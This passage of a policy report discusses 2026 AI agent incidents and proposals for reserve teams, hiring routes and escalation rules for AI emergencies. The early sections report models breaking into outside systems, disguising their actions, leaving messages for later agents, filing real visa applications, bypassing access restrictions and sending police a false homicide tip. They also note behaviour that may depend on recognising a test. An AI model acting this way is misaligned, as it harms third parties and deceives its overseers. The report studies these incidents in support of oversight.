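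AISI's incident also limits what readers can conclude from Anthropic's search. Anthropic reported that in its four cases Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. In AISI's test, one agent tried to disguise what it had done, and another left public messages that later agents found and used. Anthropic stated that its September report did not cover AISI's incident, but a reader who saw only that report would have underestimated what Mythos 5 could do.

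Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, alongside an independent report from AISI. Anthropic's assessment counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. This matters because good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not last outside it. If only Anthropic's account had been published, the public might not have known about the disagreement.

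### Visa applications and a false tip to the police

More cases emerged in October, this time mostly from ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

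In the best-known case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer explains that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

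Nearly all the applications therefore came after Anthropic learned in July that its models could mistake real systems for parts of a test. It stopped its hacking tests then, but a form-filling test with access to live websites could go wrong in much the same way. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

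In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

| What happened | When | When the developer or tester noticed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
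| Agents in AISI's test targeted real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| A model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | October |
| A model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | By early October | 9 October |

AISI noticed fastest because it had an alarm on outgoing traffic, although the alarm was general and nobody was watching the test as it ran. Anthropic analysed its July cases quickly once it looked, but the fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

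Anthropic noticed the police tip only after it had published the result of its huge search. The search may not have included that transcript, or Claude may have rated it too minor to count. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. That is probably right as a matter of computer security, but a police department might disagree about a tip reporting a made-up homicide, so the finding of "no other cases of similar severity" depends on who judges severity.

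### Early disclosure and outside review

The July report was worth publishing despite its errors. It showed other developers and testers that a simple configuration mistake could let a model attack real companies, and Anthropic urged them to check their own records. If Anthropic had warned the victims privately and waited until September to tell everyone else, the field would have learned of the risk 41 days later. Anthropic also corrected itself publicly and released the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could study it.

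Still, Anthropic searched its own records with its own model, and outsiders have no independent way to tell whether its count of four is complete. Anthropic chose the records, the search method and the threshold for severity, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Irregular, its partner in the July review, had built the faulty tests and so had a reputation to protect. None of this suggests that either company hid anything.

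METR's investigation was supposed to help with that. By 9 September, METR had signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR would investigate all four cases, and it could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. These terms were much broader than the six days and seven questions METR had at OpenAI.

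Eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the public still has only Anthropic's account of the four cases. METR may need longer, since Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the models' training and AISI said in August that it wanted METR to review its incident too.

METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, neither about these incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

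The other project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far more access, but Anthropic redacted more of its report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. The incident report should need fewer redactions where it describes what the models did, especially since one full transcript is already public. Evidence about how training shaped their behaviour is much more likely to be commercially sensitive, so readers may have to take that part on trust.

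## Reserve teams for AI emergencies

METR's three researchers at OpenAI had more analysis than they could read, and few other organisations could have lent them staff. A reserve team is one way to find extra people. Its members keep their ordinary jobs but agree to drop them in an emergency, and an organiser arranges their contracts and training beforehand. Private groups have been trying to build such teams since 2022, and in 2026 the White House ordered the creation of a federal one.

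### ALERT, a team without a payroll

The Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT, grew out of the Covid-19 pandemic. (Longtermists give great weight to how present decisions affect the distant future.) ALERT's proposers had launched Epidemic Forecasting, a research effort whose members advised legislators and international bodies. Its main shortage was often project managers, and it worked only because the core members already knew one another. *Case for emergency response teams*, which Gavin Leech co-wrote in 2022, proposed having the managers and working relationships in place before the next crisis.

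The plan was to recruit 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. They would include scientists, machine-learning specialists, lawyers and people who could deal with journalists. Once a year they would spend 7 to 14 days together on a war game or a minor real emergency. For 40 reservists, that is 280 to 560 person-days a year, a large commitment for people with other jobs.

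A "dormant" institution would host the team, much as the Mercatus Center hosted Fast Grants. It would be legally registered in several countries, have money in the bank and be able to hire people immediately. A permanent secretary would watch world events and organise the exercises.

The proposers considered a full-time team but doubted it would work, because the people they most wanted had too much other useful work to sit waiting for a crisis. They looked instead to academics, consultants and the self-employed. Doctoral students seemed especially promising because they can often change projects at short notice if their supervisors agree.

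The proposal was vague about when to activate the team. It called for a clearly specified and "relatively low" threshold, but also for a high bar for activation. It was also vague about AI, and one reader complained in the discussion that nobody had a good idea what such a team would do in an AI emergency. The incidents of 2026 have since shown that the work would include reading transcripts, repeating tests and checking a developer's account.

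ALERT started well but then faded. By October 2022 it had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and had held 30 interviews and trials to find a director and other key staff. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who later took up the idea, wrote in Manifund's *ALERT* that successive organisers had each given up because of "the vicissitudes of life". Sempere also thought earlier versions had failed to win large budgets from funders who were slow to trust them.

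Leech reported that many institutions wanted help and many people wanted to volunteer, and recruiting reservists had been fairly easy. The available explanation is limited, but keeping a team ready through quiet years seems to have been harder, since somebody has to do the work with little to show for it.

### Sentinel: forecasters with a reserve

Sempere first asked a few donors for $20,000 to $50,000 each, and the project became Sentinel. Its forecasters watch for signs of a large catastrophe and can alert its reservists. The forecasters came from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

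By August 2024 Sentinel had four forecasters and an emergency team of ten. Each week it published a report and used language models to sift about two million news items. It had raised $10,000 by March 2024 and $85,000 by July, partly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In late 2024 its founders were seeking about $346,000 for a year's work, to pay themselves full-time and expand the reserve to 20 people. Only $50,000 of that, before overheads, was for the emergency team. Sentinel may have grown since.

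In an emergency, the reservists would first try to get specialist organisations to act sooner. If no suitable organisation existed, they would do the work themselves. For example, if somebody used AI to spread persuasive falsehoods on a huge scale, they would find out whether software could recognise the messages, pay engineers to build it, and try to trace the computers involved.

Sentinel's forecasting has gone better than its response. Its emergency team had a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel, but Sentinel does not appear to have activated it for an AI event by late 2026. Sempere was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than of doing anything about it. Joel Becker, who offered the project $5,000, had worried at the outset that it might raise an alarm and nobody would respond.

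Sentinel's founders take encouragement from VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that phoned pharmacies during the pandemic to find out which had vaccine, and tracked supplies better than the government did. The project relied on pharmacists being willing to answer its questions. AI developers have no obligation to share their transcripts with volunteers, so a private reserve would be most useful when the evidence is public, as it was for Grok's images. Scanning the news would not have revealed the early warning signs inside OpenAI's test, because nobody had reported them.

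### A reserve corps for the US government

A government can offer reservists official status and access to secret information, but it hires slowly. In November 2025 O'Brien, Williams and colleagues proposed a National AI Reserve Corps to get round this problem. They wrote their report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, for the Institute for Law & AI and two partner organisations. In one of its seven crisis scenarios, an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. OpenAI's agents did so eight months after the report was published.

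The authors found that even the expedited ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance adds several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. Past drug use can also disqualify people, and agencies apply the rules inconsistently.

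Many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies. Federal conflict-of-interest rules cover these shares even before they vest, and few people would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Many other candidates cannot get security clearances because they are not US citizens, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

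The report identifies three promising hiring routes. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets agencies borrow staff from other institutions. Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, or use Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring.

| Route | Who is eligible | Main limit | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Excludes for-profit companies; the lender can end the loan at any time | Agency and lender negotiate the split |
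| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular employees or cover staff shortages | Up to about $163,000 a year, or unpaid |
| Schedule A, "critical hiring need" | Anyone | 30 days, with one extension of 30 days | Government pay scale; no unpaid option |

### Needed on Monday

Suppose an agency decides on a Thursday that it needs an engineer from an AI company by Monday. The engineer is a US citizen, owns shares in the company and has no security clearance.

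The agency cannot use the IPA here because the employer is a for-profit company. It could use the IPA to borrow a METR researcher, but lawyers on both sides would first have to agree on terms, which could take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

The agency could hire the engineer through the expert route, but it must show that its regular employees do not already do the same work. That would be hard to show at CAISI, whose own staff test models, and the review would probably run past Monday.

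Schedule A offers the best chance of a quick appointment. According to the Institute for Law & AI report, it could conceivably take "just days or a couple of weeks". But the appointment can last only 60 days in any 12 months, so it would end before a Top Secret clearance came through. The engineer would also need a building pass, a computer and accounts, which normally take a few weeks.

An agency could also contract with the engineer's company. In urgent cases it can skip open competition, and most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to contractors. But even under an existing contract, placing a new order usually takes weeks and can take two months.

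The engineer's shares are a problem on every hiring route. The agency could designate the engineer a "special government employee", a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year, which would let the engineer keep drawing a company salary. Criminal law would still bar the engineer from working on a matter that directly and predictably affected the engineer's finances or the company's. If the incident happened at the engineer's company, this would exclude the person who probably knew the model best. Agencies can grant waivers, but only case by case.

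The proposed corps would do most of this in advance. A permanent office would recruit experts, arrange their clearances, resolve their conflicts of interest as far as possible and train them together, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would become special government employees with job protection like that of military reservists. The proposal also includes "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts go through clearance in advance and bill only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already awards contracts for goods and services before disasters. With either arrangement, the engineer could realistically start on Monday, provided the employer agreed.

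It is less clear how often reservists would need the clearances. METR's researchers could start on OpenAI's transcripts the same evening OpenAI agreed to share them. Without that consent, even a reservist with a clearance would not have seen them. Clearances matter more if a foreign state is behind an attack or a military system has failed, and the authors reasonably reply that nobody can know in advance which kind of crisis will come. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so 100 would cost more than $500,000, a small sum by federal standards.

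### A federal reserve on paper

The White House has adopted the general idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum directs the creation of an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* had proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve," among other ways to bring AI talent into government quickly.

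Creating a reserve by memorandum is much easier than filling it. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* refers to the rush to train scientists after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. It is unclear whether the new reserve had recruited or cleared anybody by early December 2026, or whether its rules solve the problem of company shares. O'Brien and colleagues say special pay rates and a hiring route for AI experts would be easier to secure through Congress, because only Congress can grant some of the flexibility they want.

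The choice of host also affects recruitment. The authors compare the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Several researchers at leading AI companies told the authors they would be less likely to join a programme run by Homeland Security, partly because they objected to the department's work. NIST houses CAISI, which understands the models but is small and has little experience of emergencies.

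### Deciding when to call the team out

A reserve also needs a rule for when to activate it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They advised developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They also said governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. The federal practices of October 2026 also recommend rehearsals but leave them voluntary.

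The most detailed attempt at a rule comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed it to decide when an incident needs international coordination, so it would need some changes before anyone used it to call out reservists. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
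3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its parameters, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, even without proven harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
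7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" means no international action. The authors tried the criteria on ten incidents and then varied the details to see when the outcome would change.

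| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Hackers linked to the Chinese state using Claude for espionage; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted where AI developers collect training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
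| No action | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The paper gives no error rate, and one based on ten incidents would mean little. It reports that sudden, serious events with an obvious AI cause were easy to classify. Harms that build up across many people were much harder, because a single altered photo or troubling conversation rarely looks severe. The fourth criterion helped by letting the assessor judge such cases as a group.

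Even then, the Grok images and the psychological harm scored 3 out of 5 in several categories and never reached 4, the level that counts as severe. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both passed the severity test once the assessor considered the categories together. A stricter assessor could have decided differently, so these two results seem to have depended more on judgement than on the written scale. The authors acknowledge that assessors might disagree and recommend testing the criteria with a wider group.

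The ricin case led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, which is a more serious problem for a reserve team. Requiring confirmation may be sensible before calling in foreign governments, but part of a rapid-response team's job should be to find out whether AI was involved. A reserve could borrow the third criterion, which would have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents, and drop the requirement to establish an AI cause first.

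For slow harms such as the effects of chatbots on mental health, the authors suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do for fraud. But developers hold most of the necessary data and have the least incentive to report it.

The criteria also cover only incidents, so a model that turns out to be far better at hacking than expected but has harmed nobody might not trigger any of them. A separate rule could activate a team when an official tester's hardest test is beaten by a model, as AISI's Zero Energy network was in November 2026.

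Whoever makes the decision should be able to start with a small team. Ten reservists at $1,000 a day would cost $20,000 for two days, and they could go home if the event turned out to be minor. Because a false alarm on that scale is affordable, the threshold should be low for a first look and higher for calling up the full team.

### Preparing for jobs instead of scenarios

Besides a rule for activating the team, an organiser needs a way to decide whom to recruit. Predictions of the most likely crises are a weak basis for that choice because they have a poor record. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's planners did not anticipate a virus that spread from people without symptoms.

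*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a varied set of scenarios and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. The paper uses four classes of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, it chooses three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and gives scenarios for the eight possible combinations. It describes each capability a government would need as an action paired with a target, such as "contain" with "models already in use".

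Raters then judge whether each capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well the capability would work and how much damage it might do. The method does not require agreement on which scenario is most likely.

In the small pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the authors do not put much weight on the scores. Twelve of the 13 generally needed preparation. A capability was needed but could not be improvised in 62% of the combinations the team examined for loss-of-control scenarios, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more.

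Getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies tested. Both fell sharply when only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright were counted, while containment of models already in use rose to the top. That makes sense, since coordination helps in most crises but doesn't by itself shut down a model.

This approach favours recruiting reservists who can do jobs that come up in many different crises, such as reconstructing what an agent did or reproducing a dangerous behaviour. It also shows that calling up experts cannot make up for missing legal powers, such as the power to demand a transcript or order a shutdown. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with developers and foreign regulators already exist, but they do not say when a government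 should act.

### Will the reservists come?

Reserve teams become less effective if nobody uses them. Most members will be working on AI in their day jobs, which should keep their technical skills fresh, but they change employers, lose touch with one another and forget the procedures. Clearances can also expire. A contractor's employee who has not used classified access for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. The history of ALERT suggests that the organisers may be the first to leave.

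Annual exercises would help a reserve team prepare, but investigating real incidents would probably help more. METR has documented dozens of agent incidents, so the team would have enough cases to study. Every month or two, a few members could investigate a minor case, publish a first finding and learn which parts of the arrangement fail. Funders could also use this work to judge the reserve between emergencies.

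The harder problem is that an AI crisis can create urgent work for everyone at once. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic was searching its own records. If the government had called reservists from Anthropic that week, the company would have had good reason to keep them. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in the IPA, which lets a university or nonprofit withdraw its employee just when the government needs help.

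ALERT's standard of 90% availability is therefore too optimistic. At that rate, about 36 of 40 reservists would turn up. If half of the 40 worked for AI developers and all the developers kept their staff back, only about 18 would come. Even with permission to take part, developers' employees would also face questions about investigating their own company or a rival. A reserve could include some of them for their knowledge of the newest models, but it should be able to work without them. Academics, nonprofit researchers and people who have recently left the companies would be a safer core.

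Permanent staff avoid many of these difficulties. They have passes, clearances and colleagues they know, and their employer wants them to work on the crisis. O'Brien and colleagues object that paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would cost too much, that federal pay limits would probably make hiring them impossible, and that people at the companies have the most current knowledge. Those are good reasons against a full permanent emergency team, but a government still needs some of its own experts.

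When an agency uses contractors, federal rules require it to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work, so that the contractors do not end up making the agency's decisions. Reservists need much the same supervision, because somebody has to choose the questions, divide up the evidence and notice when an analysis is wrong. Volunteers did this for themselves during the Morris worm outbreak, but in an AI incident the permanent staff would also have to negotiate access with the developer before the reservists arrived.
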